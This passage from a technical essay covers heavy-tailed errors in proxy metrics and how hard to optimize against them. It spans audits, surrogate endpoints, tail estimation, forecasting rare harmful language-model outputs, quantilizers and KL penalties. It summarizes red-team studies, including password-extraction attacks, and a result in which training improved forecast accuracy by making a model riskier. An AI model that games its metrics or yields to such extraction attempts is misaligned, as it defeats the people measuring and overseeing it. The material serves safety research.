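If the fault inflates scores, auditing the top scores finds it with far fewer audits. In the population above, all ten faulty options are in the top 100, so 25 random audits of those 100 have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Sampling at random from all 10,000 options would take nearly 2,600 audits for the same chance. This advantage disappears if the fault lowers scores or leaves them unchanged.

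Detecting a fault is also much easier than measuring it. If a fault occurs in one of every 1,000 decisions, 3,000 random audits will find three instances on average, which is far too few to estimate how heavy the tail is.

### Outcomes that appear only after selection

Sometimes the goal can be measured only for options that someone has already selected. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives two examples. Courts learn whether defendants return for trial only if a judge releases them. Child welfare agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they choose to investigate.

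*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that software would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right, but there were no records for loans that the officer refused and the software would have approved.

Suppose there are 1,000 applications and the software would approve 600. Officers approved 500 of those 600 and refused the other 100. Of the 500 approved borrowers, 25 defaulted. The default rate among the software's choices could then be anything from 25 in 600 (4.2%) to 125 in 600 (20.8%), depending on how many of the 100 refused applicants would have defaulted. On those 100 applications, the software could make anywhere from 100 more errors than the officers, if everyone would default, to 100 fewer, if everyone would repay.

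An assessor can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how far the average outcome of unselected cases differs from that of selected cases with the same recorded details, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does. If the 100 refused applicants would default at one to three times the 5% rate of approved applicants, they add 5 to 15 defaults, and the overall rate is between 5.0% and 6.7%. This range is only as reliable as the assumption, since officers may have refused people for reasons they didn't record.

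Random assignment solves part of the problem without anyone following up the refused applicants. Suppose officers without software advice approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 60 default, while officers with it approve 580 of another 1,000, of whom 45 default. If applicants were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would default. The advised officers approved 15 fewer of them, so they must have refused about 15 more. They refused 20 more applicants in total, so they must also have refused about five more who would have repaid.

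In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a randomized trial of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. The score's recommendations did not make a judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate. D'Amour explains that the accuracy of a system working alone can only be estimated as a range, because the system may release people whom the judge detained.

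The most direct remedy is to give every option some chance of selection. DWP does this when it reviews a random control sample of advance requests alongside the high-scoring ones. A lender could approve a small random share of the applications it would normally reject and accept the losses from extra defaults as the cost of the audit. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants just to get a sample, so the assessor there may have to accept a wide range.

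Selection can also change the outcome being measured. If the care programme quickly improved patients' health, enrolled patients would look healthier than they had been when selected, and their scores would seem too high. Obermeyer and colleagues checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

### Outcomes that arrive years later

When the goal takes years to observe, assessors often measure a surrogate, an earlier result that should predict it. For example, doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for later heart attacks. A surrogate can safely replace the goal if the treatment affects the goal only through the surrogate and the assessor can work out the surrogate's own effect on the goal.

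A correlation between the two is much weaker evidence. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a treatment that improves the surrogate on average, where a better surrogate improves the goal on average, and yet the treatment makes the goal worse. There are several ways for this to happen:

- The treatment does harm by another route. A drug might prevent five deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering their blood pressure and cause 12 by damaging their livers.
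- The surrogate improves in the wrong people. Suppose a treatment raises it by one point in 90% of patients, for whom a point is worth one day of life, and lowers it by three points in the other 10%, for whom a point is worth ten days. The average surrogate rises by 0.6 points, but average life falls by 2.1 days.
- Something else affects both the surrogate and the goal, so that they rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

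The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a real case with deadly results. People who have had a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death if they have frequent extra heartbeats, and several drugs suppress those beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, who had already responded well on the surrogate, were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

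After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count in Journal Watch (1991) was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on a placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The researchers did not know how the drugs caused the extra deaths. In a trial with 50 patients in each group, these rates would have meant about four deaths on the drugs and two on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

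CAST tested particular drugs in people who had recently had a heart attack. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied its results to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Whether a surrogate fails or succeeds in one population, there is reason to check it in another.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better surrogate values must tend to have better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate upwards across its whole range, and treated people must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. An assessor can check the treatment's effect on the surrogate early, but comparing treated and untreated people with the same surrogate value requires data on the final outcome, which the surrogate was meant to replace.

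A good average result can hide serious harm to a few people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes a case where the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate harms nobody, but the treatment still harms some people. If that harm is rare and extreme, a study of average effects may miss it for the same reason that a small random audit does.

### Surrogates across many experiments

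A company that has run many similar experiments can compare past surrogate results with the outcomes that followed. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this for 200 tests of recommendation algorithms at Netflix, in which 1,098 groups of users each received a changed version. The goal was the change's effect on a daily measure of user behaviour, averaged over 63 days. The surrogate was a forecast of that average from the first 14 days of the same measure.

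For each group, Netflix could conclude that the change had a significant benefit, significant harm or no significant effect. The forecast and the full measurement led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. This is less impressive given that the full measurement found no significant effect in about 79% of groups, so always predicting that result would have been right about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 95% agreement implies only 5% disagreement. The forecast found no significant effect in about 86.5% of groups, 7.5 percentage points more than the full measurement, so the two must have disagreed at least 7.5% of the time.

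The results for changes worth launching are more informative. The forecast identified 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit after 63 days. Of the changes it would have launched, 79% had such a benefit, 21% had no significant effect, and none were significantly harmful.

None of the 1,098 groups showed such a reversal, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as about one in 370. But groups in the same test share a control group and often test similar ideas, so they are not fully independent. If they provide only as much evidence as 200 independent groups, the rate could be as high as one in 67.

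Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are still worthwhile. They find only 65% of the good changes, so a team would need to run about 53% more tests for the same total gain, but it could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones, that their benefits add up and that additional tests cost little.

The differences between forecast and full measurement averaged almost zero, but extreme differences were more common than under a normal distribution. That alone doesn't establish a heavy tail in the strict sense, because tests of different sizes have different amounts of random error, and mixing them also produces more extreme values than a single normal distribution would.

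Netflix later built another surrogate from several short-term measures. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company judged it on 123 past tests, adopted it and then computed it for 257 tests. Netflix chose the 123 tests because they resembled the ones in which it planned to use the metric, so the results are relevant to small changes in recommendations but provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of change. Practitioners quoted in *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) also warned that simple forecasts of this type may do poorly for new products, radical changes and rare events such as travel bookings.

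### Goals on which auditors disagree

Two auditors may score the same option differently because one made a mistake. The assessor can measure this error by having both score some of the same options independently. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 2, and their errors are independent and equally large, each auditor's error has a standard deviation of 2/√2, or 1.41. If the gaps measured in the audit have a standard deviation of 3, the real gaps then have a standard deviation of only √(9 − 2), or 2.65.

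An auditor's mistake can also look like an enormous gap, so a second auditor should check the largest gaps. The second auditor should also recheck some ordinary results, because otherwise the audit would correct mistakes that created false extremes but miss those that hid real ones.

Auditors may also disagree because they have different ideas of what the system should achieve. *Judging facts, judging norms* distinguishes factual labels from judgements about whether someone has broken a rule, and criticises the common assumption that factual labels can replace those judgements. If a system influences detention, an auditor who scores only the factual question of whether a defendant is likely to reoffend has not measured the system's goal, which depends on whether the court should detain that person.

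Averaging the scores of people who want different things may produce a goal that none of them holds. Auditing the metric against each goal separately is better, and the three health models make this possible. Someone who mainly wants to prevent emergency visits and hospital stays would choose the avoidable-cost model, whose top group accounts for 21.5% of those costs. Someone who wants to reach the sickest patients would choose the chronic-conditions model, whose top group accounts for 14.8% of active conditions, compared with 13.0% for the avoidable-cost model. Neither person has a reason to choose the total-cost model, which does worse than the avoidable-cost model on both goals.

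## Estimating how heavy the tail is

An audit sample usually misses the worst gaps because they are so rare. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, provides methods for finding a pattern in the largest observations and extending it beyond the sample.

Suppose an assessor audits 1,000 options drawn at random from the pool. The five largest gaps are 100, 60, 40, 30 and 25, and the next largest is 20. The assessor wants to know how often a gap would exceed 1,000, ten times the largest in the sample. If the audit also included options picked from among the top scores, each gap would need the weight described in the previous section.

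### Plotting the largest gaps

One useful plot shows, for each gap size, the share of audited options with a gap at least that large, with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law gives a straight line with slope −a, while a light tail curves downwards increasingly steeply. In the example, the share falls sixfold, from 6 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, as the gap grows fivefold, from 20 to 100, so the slope is about −1.1.

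A quantile plot compares data with a particular distribution by plotting each sorted observation against the value the distribution would typically produce at that rank. A straight line means the distribution fits, and an upward bend in a plot against the exponential distribution suggests a heavy tail. The five gaps exceed 20 by 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. Five sorted draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 would average 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28. The slopes between successive points are 20, 30, 40 and 40, so the line bends upwards slightly, but plots of five draws from an exponential distribution often bend as much.

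The mean excess is the average overshoot beyond a threshold. As shown earlier, it stays constant as the threshold rises for an exponential tail and increases with slope 1/(a − 1) for a power law. *When does the mean excess plot look linear?* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2010) describes the usual way to read a plot of it, which is to check whether the line is straight above some threshold and then whether it slopes up or down. In the example, the mean excess rises from 31 at a threshold of 20 to 40 at a threshold of 40. That slope of 9/20 implies that a is about 3.2, a much lighter tail than the first plot suggested.

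The mean excess is least reliable when the tail is heaviest. If a is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite, and if a is slightly above 1, much of it comes from gaps too rare to appear in the sample. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) calls the mean excess plot "of limited value when dealing with heavy tails" for this reason, and proposes an alternative that does not need a finite mean.

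### The Hill estimate

The Hill estimate, which the statistician Bruce Hill proposed in 1975, gives a number for the exponent directly. Let k be the number of gaps above a threshold u, and x₁ to x_k those gaps. The estimate is

1/a ≈ (1/k) × Σ ln(xᵢ/u).

The average of ln(x/u) estimates 1/a because taking logarithms turns a power law into an exponential distribution. If x follows a power law that starts at u, the chance that ln(x/u) exceeds t is the chance that x exceeds ueᵗ, which is e^(−at). An exponential distribution with rate a has a mean of 1/a. The standard error of the estimate, or the typical size of its random error, is roughly the estimate divided by √k, where k is the number of values averaged.

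With u = 20, the five logarithms are 1.61, 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22. Their average, 0.81, estimates 1/a, so a is about 1.24. The standard error of 1/a is 0.81/√5, or 0.36. Changing 1/a by one standard error in either direction gives values of a from 0.86 to 2.24. The gap has an infinite mean if a is 0.86, but a finite mean and variance if a is 2.24.

The Hill estimate cannot show that a tail is heavy, because it assumes a power law. Any set of gaps above a positive threshold gives a positive value of 1/a, even if the gaps follow a normal distribution. The estimate can also make a heavy tail look lighter than it is. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* simulated distributions with infinite variance and found that when the true exponent was just below 2, the estimated exponent tended to be too high, which could lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the variance was finite.

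The estimate also depends on where zero lies on the scale. If every option's metric score were 20 points higher, every gap would grow by 20. The ranking would stay the same, but the estimate of a from the same five options would rise from 1.24 to 1.97.

### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

A more flexible method doesn't assume in advance that the tail is heavy. Above a high enough threshold, the excesses of most common distributions approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an excess is larger than x is

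(1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape γ sets the weight of the tail. A positive γ means a power law with a = 1/γ, a γ of zero means an exponential tail, and a negative γ means that the gap has an upper limit. Statisticians usually write the shape as ξ, but we use γ here because ξ stands for the gap in the equation M = G + ξ.

This flexibility makes the fit less precise. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the standard error of γ in large samples as about (1 + γ)/√k for a maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the parameters that make the data most probable. For γ = 0.81 and five gaps, this formula gives a standard error of 0.81, more than twice that of the Hill estimate.

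The table shows different fits to the same five excesses. The method of probability-weighted moments, which hydrologists often use, matches averages that give more weight to smaller values. The maximum-likelihood fit excludes a meaningless solution in which the upper limit equals the largest gap.

| Method | Shape γ | Chance of a gap above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hill estimate | 0.81 | 4 in 100,000 |
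| Generalized Pareto, probability-weighted moments | 0.28 | 5 in 10 million |
| Exponential tail | 0 | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Generalized Pareto, maximum likelihood | −0.42 | zero |

The maximum-likelihood fit implies that no gap can exceed about 130. The five gaps are about 2.4 times as probable under this fit as under the Hill power law, far too small a difference to decide between them. So the audit doesn't establish that the tail is heavy, and the Hill row depends on an assumption that five gaps are too few to test.

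### Moving the threshold

All these methods need a threshold. If it is too high, few gaps remain and the random error is large. If it is too low, the fit includes ordinary gaps that may follow a different pattern from the extreme ones. *Extreme value analysis of actuarial risks* (2011) concludes that no data set has a single best threshold. Analysts therefore repeat the estimate at several thresholds and look for a range in which it stays roughly constant.

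| Threshold | Gaps above it | Hill estimate of 1/a | a | Chance of a gap above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.81 | 1.24 | 4 in 100,000 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.37 | 2 in 100,000 |
| 40 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.51 | 2 in 100,000 |

The estimates all reuse the same gaps, including those of 100 and 60 in every row, so their agreement is not evidence that another 1,000 audits would give a similar result. Belzile and Davison suggest having at least about 20 values above the threshold. In the example, 5 in 1,000 gaps exceed the threshold of 20, so getting 20 such gaps would take about 4,000 audits.

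Different methods can give different estimates even with thousands of observations. Belzile and Davison compared methods on 3,311 daily rainfall totals from summers in the Italian city of Padova, using thresholds that left between 17 and 663 totals. Hill's method gave much higher estimates of the shape than the generalized Pareto fit. The generalized Pareto shape varied with the threshold, but the fit's forecast of the level that rainfall would exceed about once in 100 years hardly changed. The forecast from Hill's method rose steadily as more totals were included. An assessor who cares about gaps above 1,000 should therefore check whether the estimated chance of such gaps is stable, as well as whether the exponent is.

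### The cost of extrapolating

The Hill estimate becomes a forecast through the formula

P(gap > x) ≈ (k/n) × (u/x)^a,

where n is the number of audits. For a gap above 1,000 this is 0.005 × (20/1,000)^1.24, or about 4 in 100,000. One standard error either way in 1/a moves the result from about 8 in 10 million to 2 in 10,000. In a system that makes a million decisions, the expected number of such gaps could then be anything from less than one to about 175.

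The forecast becomes more uncertain the further it extrapolates. For gaps above 200, twice the largest in the sample, the same range of exponents changes the forecast by a factor of about 24. For gaps above 1,000, the factor is more than 200. With 100 gaps above the threshold instead of five, the factor would be less than 3 even at 1,000, if the power law continues that far. But collecting 100 such gaps would take about 20,000 audits.

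The audit can hardly rule out any of these forecasts. Even if 2 in every 10,000 options had gaps above 1,000, auditing 1,000 options would find none of them about 82% of the time. An assessor who uses the exponent to decide how strictly the system may select should therefore consider the whole range of estimates and give particular weight to those that imply the heaviest tails.

### Cost overruns in IT projects

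Information technology budgets provide a much larger set of real gaps. The budget is a metric that makes a project look better than it is whenever the true cost turns out higher. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014, including both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. They measured the overrun as the actual cost divided by the estimate, so a project that finished on budget scored 1.

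The median ratio of actual cost to budget was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. Overruns and underruns were about equally common, so a manager who looked only at typical projects would have seen little to worry about. The largest ratio was 280, for a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues estimated a density exponent of 2.3 for ratios above 2, which is equivalent to a tail exponent of 1.3. This implies a finite mean and an infinite variance. The tail contained 495 projects, and the largest of that many draws from this power law would typically be about 236, close to the observed maximum of 280.

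The estimated tail exponent depends on the threshold. When the fit included every project that ran over budget, the exponent was 2.2, which implies a finite variance. For thresholds between about 7 and 19, it fell below 1, which implies an infinite mean. The standard error also depends on whether the analyst fixes the threshold in advance. It was 0.06 with the threshold fixed at 2. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues repeatedly resampled the projects and chose the threshold again each time, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.20.

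Their tests rejected a log-normal distribution but not a power law. However, they tested the power law above a ratio of 2 and the log-normal above 10, which weakens the comparison. With a threshold of 1 for both, the power law still fitted better, but its exponent was 2.2, which implies a lighter tail. The data are good evidence of a very heavy tail, though its exponent remains uncertain.

The sample was also biased. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues contacted took part, and firms that track their projects carefully may be more willing to share data. The data leave out cancelled projects too. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that both omissions make the sample look better than the full population. But about half of the projects came from freedom of information requests to American government agencies, so they did not depend on volunteers. The power-law fit for these projects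 did not differ significantly from the fit for the firms' projects.

A heavy tail in ratios is also different from a heavy tail in money. The project with the largest ratio lost less than half a million dollars, while a far smaller ratio on a large project could cost hundreds of millions. An assessor has to decide whether to measure the gap as a ratio or in money before estimating its tail.

### The scores of two reward models

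Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two publicly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on the language model Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha.

They used each reward model to score 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Then they examined quantile plots and plots of the Hill estimate at different thresholds.

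Pythia's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal. On the chatbot's texts, the Hill estimate never settled at a constant value, as it would have for a power law. Starling's scores on the random strings were harder to interpret. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier on the exponential quantile plot, and the Hill estimate of 1/a fluctuated around 0.20, which would mean an exponent of about 5 if the tail really were a power law.

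Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an optimization method to search for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 2.2. It was so improbable that a chatbot that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from its original behaviour, about as much as best-of-n selection with n = 1.7 million, while its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This suggests that a policy cannot obtain enormous rewards from these models while staying close to its original behaviour, although the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

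All these measurements are of the metric, because Kwa and colleagues had no measure of the goal and so could not calculate the gap. If the goal and the gap are independent, a heavy upper tail in the gap also gives the metric a heavy upper tail, because the goal does not tend to be lower when the gap is large. In that case, a light-tailed metric implies that large positive gaps are rare.

If the gap and the goal value are not independent, a very low goal value can offset a very large gap and leave an ordinary score. For example, an answer with a goal value of −1,000 and a gap of 1,001 has a score of 1, which would not stand out in a plot of scores. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that two heavy tails can cancel in this way, but consider it unusual. Whether it is unusual for a given system depends on how much damage one option can do, which its scores don't measure. The results are therefore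 modest evidence that these two models have light-tailed errors, and little evidence about newer or larger models.

### A tail that differs by goal value

An audit that measures the gap directly can still mislead if good and bad options have different tails. Suppose 90% of options are good. One in 20 of these has a gap above 10, and beyond that point the gaps follow a power law with a tail exponent of 4. Of the 10% that are bad, only one in 200 has a gap above 10, but their tail exponent is 1.5.

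A random sample of 1,000 options would contain, on average, about 45 good options and 0.5 bad options with gaps above 10. The Hill estimate for all the gaps together would be close to 4, which implies that the chance of a gap above 1,000 is about 6 in 10 billion. The true chance is about 5 in 10 million, nearly 800 times higher, and almost all gaps that large belong to bad options.

Estimating the tail separately for good and bad options would solve the problem if there were enough data, but the assessor learns which options are bad only by auditing them. At these rates, finding 20 bad options with gaps above 10 would take about 40,000 random audits. The assessor may get an earlier warning if the few largest gaps come mostly from bad options while the moderate ones do not, although with only a handful of cases this pattern could be chance.

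### Forecasting rare answers from language models

Developers of language models may test a model on a few thousand queries before it answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller evaluation. They forecast the tail of a risk score rather than of a gap between metric and goal, but the extrapolation problem is the same.

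A single answer to a query is either harmful or not, so an evaluation without any harmful answers seems to contain no information about the tail. Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability p that a query produces the harmful behaviour. This can reveal that one query is much riskier than another even if neither has yet produced a harmful answer. They converted each probability into a score,

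ψ = −ln(−ln p),

then plotted the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. They fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to rarer queries.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a score above −3 (a failure probability of about 2 in a billion) and one in 1,000 has a score above −2 (about 6 in 10,000). The line then predicts that one query in 10,000 will score above −1 (about 7%) and one in 100,000 above 0 (about 37%). A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failure, although the line predicts that a much larger deployment would include queries with a high probability of failure.

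Most of their tests covered requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries from the same source. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model to all the evaluation queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

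| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Fitting the line to the tail worked better than fitting a curve to all the scores, but its error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low can make an unsafe release look safe. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal model.

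These results mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and checked whether they contained a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in three-quarters of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. In all the tests, the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the results don't show how well the method would work if users changed their approach.

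### Measuring rare outputs with fewer samples

When harmful answers are rare, finding them by sampling complete answers takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled responses was harmful for 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

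To avoid so much sampling, they altered each model's internal activations so that it produced harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method, called importance sampling, corrects for the excess of harmful answers, just as an audit corrects for drawing extra options from the top scores. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For instance, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000, while 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

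Small changes in wording could greatly change the risk. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but one rewording raised it to 19%. An audit that tested only the original wording would have missed almost all of the risk.

Angell and colleagues also used a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and report that the forecasts were reliable. This was an easier test than those of Jones and colleagues, because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. Each original question had 25 rewordings, so nearly every question must have had versions in both sets.

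### When the evaluation lacks the dangerous cases

The forecast of Jones and colleagues did worse on harder tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

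They divide the error into three parts:

- **Noise:** the ten highest scores vary by chance from one evaluation set to another. With the usual way of placing them on the plot, this tends to make the forecast too high.
- **Curvature:** the tail may not follow a straight line. If it is heavier than the line implies, the forecast is too low, and if it is lighter, the forecast is too high.
- **Missing cases:** the evaluation may lack a rare, dangerous kind of input. The forecast then describes only the common kinds and may be far too low.

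In their main language-model test, they instructed a model never to reveal a password and then tried to extract it. Highly effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none about 87% of the time, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. If common prompts carry little information about the rare attacks, no forecasting method can make up for an evaluation set that lacks them.

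Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and trained the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced it by a factor of less than 6. But in a second experiment, where an agent crossed a grid with rare traps, training for accurate forecasts reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training only for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15.

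Forecast accuracy is also a metric, and a model can improve it by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum blocked any part of an update that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk score, and the highest risk fell sharply. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work on the most capable systems.

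A change in users after release causes a similar error. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the untrained model's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but this required samples of the stronger attacks. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions can be almost identical by KL divergence and still have very different extremes once the deployment is large enough. A developer who finds that new queries closely resemble the old ones on average therefore cannot rule out worse extremes.

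## Deciding how hard to select on the metric

An audit gives the decision-maker some idea of how the gap behaves, both among ordinary options and near the top of the ranking. They can then decide what fraction of the options to select. A large fraction makes little use of a helpful metric, but if the fraction is too small, most of the selected options can be ones that scored well only because the metric was wrong about them.

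### A limit based on the correlation

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction ε of the options, which requires knowing only the correlation ρ between the metric and the goal. Under this rule, a system would keep about half of all options even at a correlation of 0.9.

The rule comes from the case of a bounded goal and a power-law gap, and even there, following it can mean stopping too early. In the earlier example with ε = 0.5 and a tail exponent of 3, keeping 50% of the options gives an average goal of 0.74, while keeping 12% gives 0.88.

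The rule is much further off in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own example with power laws on both sides, where a = 2.5 for the gap, c = 6 for the goal and ε = 1/256. Errors start to outnumber genuine high scores at the cut-off m that gap and goal are equally likely to reach on their own. The goal reaches m with probability m^(−c) and the gap with probability (η/m)^a, where η is the smallest possible gap and is proportional to ε. The two probabilities are equal when

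m = η^(−a/(c − a)),

and each is then η^(ac/(c − a)). The safe fraction therefore shrinks in proportion to ε to the power 4.3, not in proportion to ε. With the paper's constants, errors take over at about one option in 4.6 million, close to the one in four million at which the plotted example shows harm. The rule would have stopped at one in 256.

The correlation between the metric and the goal is therefore not enough to decide how hard to select. A decision-maker who knows little about the tails needs a rule that limits the damage whatever their shape.

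### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks an option at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, as ranked by the metric. The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) lists it among the alternatives to unrestricted optimization of a flawed metric. A quantilizer's average result is the average goal of the selected group when α = q, so the earlier tables also describe quantilizers.

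The rule limits expected harm to 1/q times that of the base distribution. To prove this, let p(x) be the base probability of option x, and let h(x) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer picks each option in the top fraction with probability p(x)/q and never picks any other. Its expected harm is therefore

(1/q) × Σ p(x)h(x),

where the sum covers only the top fraction. Including the remaining options can only increase the sum, and the sum over all options is the expected harm of the base distribution.

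The proof holds whatever the shape of the gap and however it depends on the goal. In the population with ten faulty options at a goal value of −5, each faulty option counts as a harm of 5 and the rest count as zero. A random draw from all 10,000 options has an expected harm of 0.005. With q = 1%, the limit is 0.5, and the actual expected harm is also 0.5, because ten of the 100 selected options are faulty. With q = 0.1%, both are 5. Since the harm reaches the limit in these cases, no tighter limit can hold without further assumptions.

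A quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score on the metric of any rule that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. Any other such rule would move probability from higher scores to lower ones.

The guarantee depends on the base distribution being fairly safe. If the harm follows a power law with a tail exponent of 1 or less, its average is infinite and the limit is useless. Even a finite average may be hard to establish. After 3,000 random audits without a harmful option, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so a quantilizer with q = 1% might choose a harmful option 10% of the time. Reducing that figure to 1% would take 30,000 clean audits.

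Auditing the top 1% directly would give the same assurance after only about 300 clean audits. The quantilizer's limit is therefore most useful when people have long experience of the base distribution but can't check the high-scoring options before acting on them.

That experience must also remain relevant. If fraudsters learn which claims score well and submit more of them, the pool changes and the old estimate of harm no longer applies. Selection also compounds over long plans. An agent that quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of steps 10¹⁰ times as likely as before. Quantilizing over complete plans with the same q limits the factor to 10.

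### Why a KL penalty fails under heavy tails

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with a penalty instead. They train the model to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base model gives an answer probability Q and the new policy gives it probability P, the divergence is

KL = Σ P ln(P/Q).

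Because the KL divergence uses a logarithm, rare, extreme answers can become much more likely while adding little to it. An answer that becomes 10,000 times as likely contributes only 9.2 times its new probability, which may still be tiny.

Suppose that under the base model the metric follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, a tail exponent of 3 and therefore a mean of 1.5. The chance of a score above t is t⁻³. A new policy raises that chance to 1/t and otherwise leaves the proportions unchanged. Scores above t average 1.5t, so these answers contribute 1.5 to the average metric however large t is. The KL divergence is

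(1/t) ln(t²) + (1 − 1/t) ln((1 − 1/t)/(1 − t⁻³)).

The table also gives the KL divergence for the same move when the metric has an exponential tail, where the original chance of exceeding t is e^(−t).

| t | Average metric, power law | KL, power law | KL, exponential tail | Chi-squared, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.84 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 0.082 | 0.94 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 1,000 |

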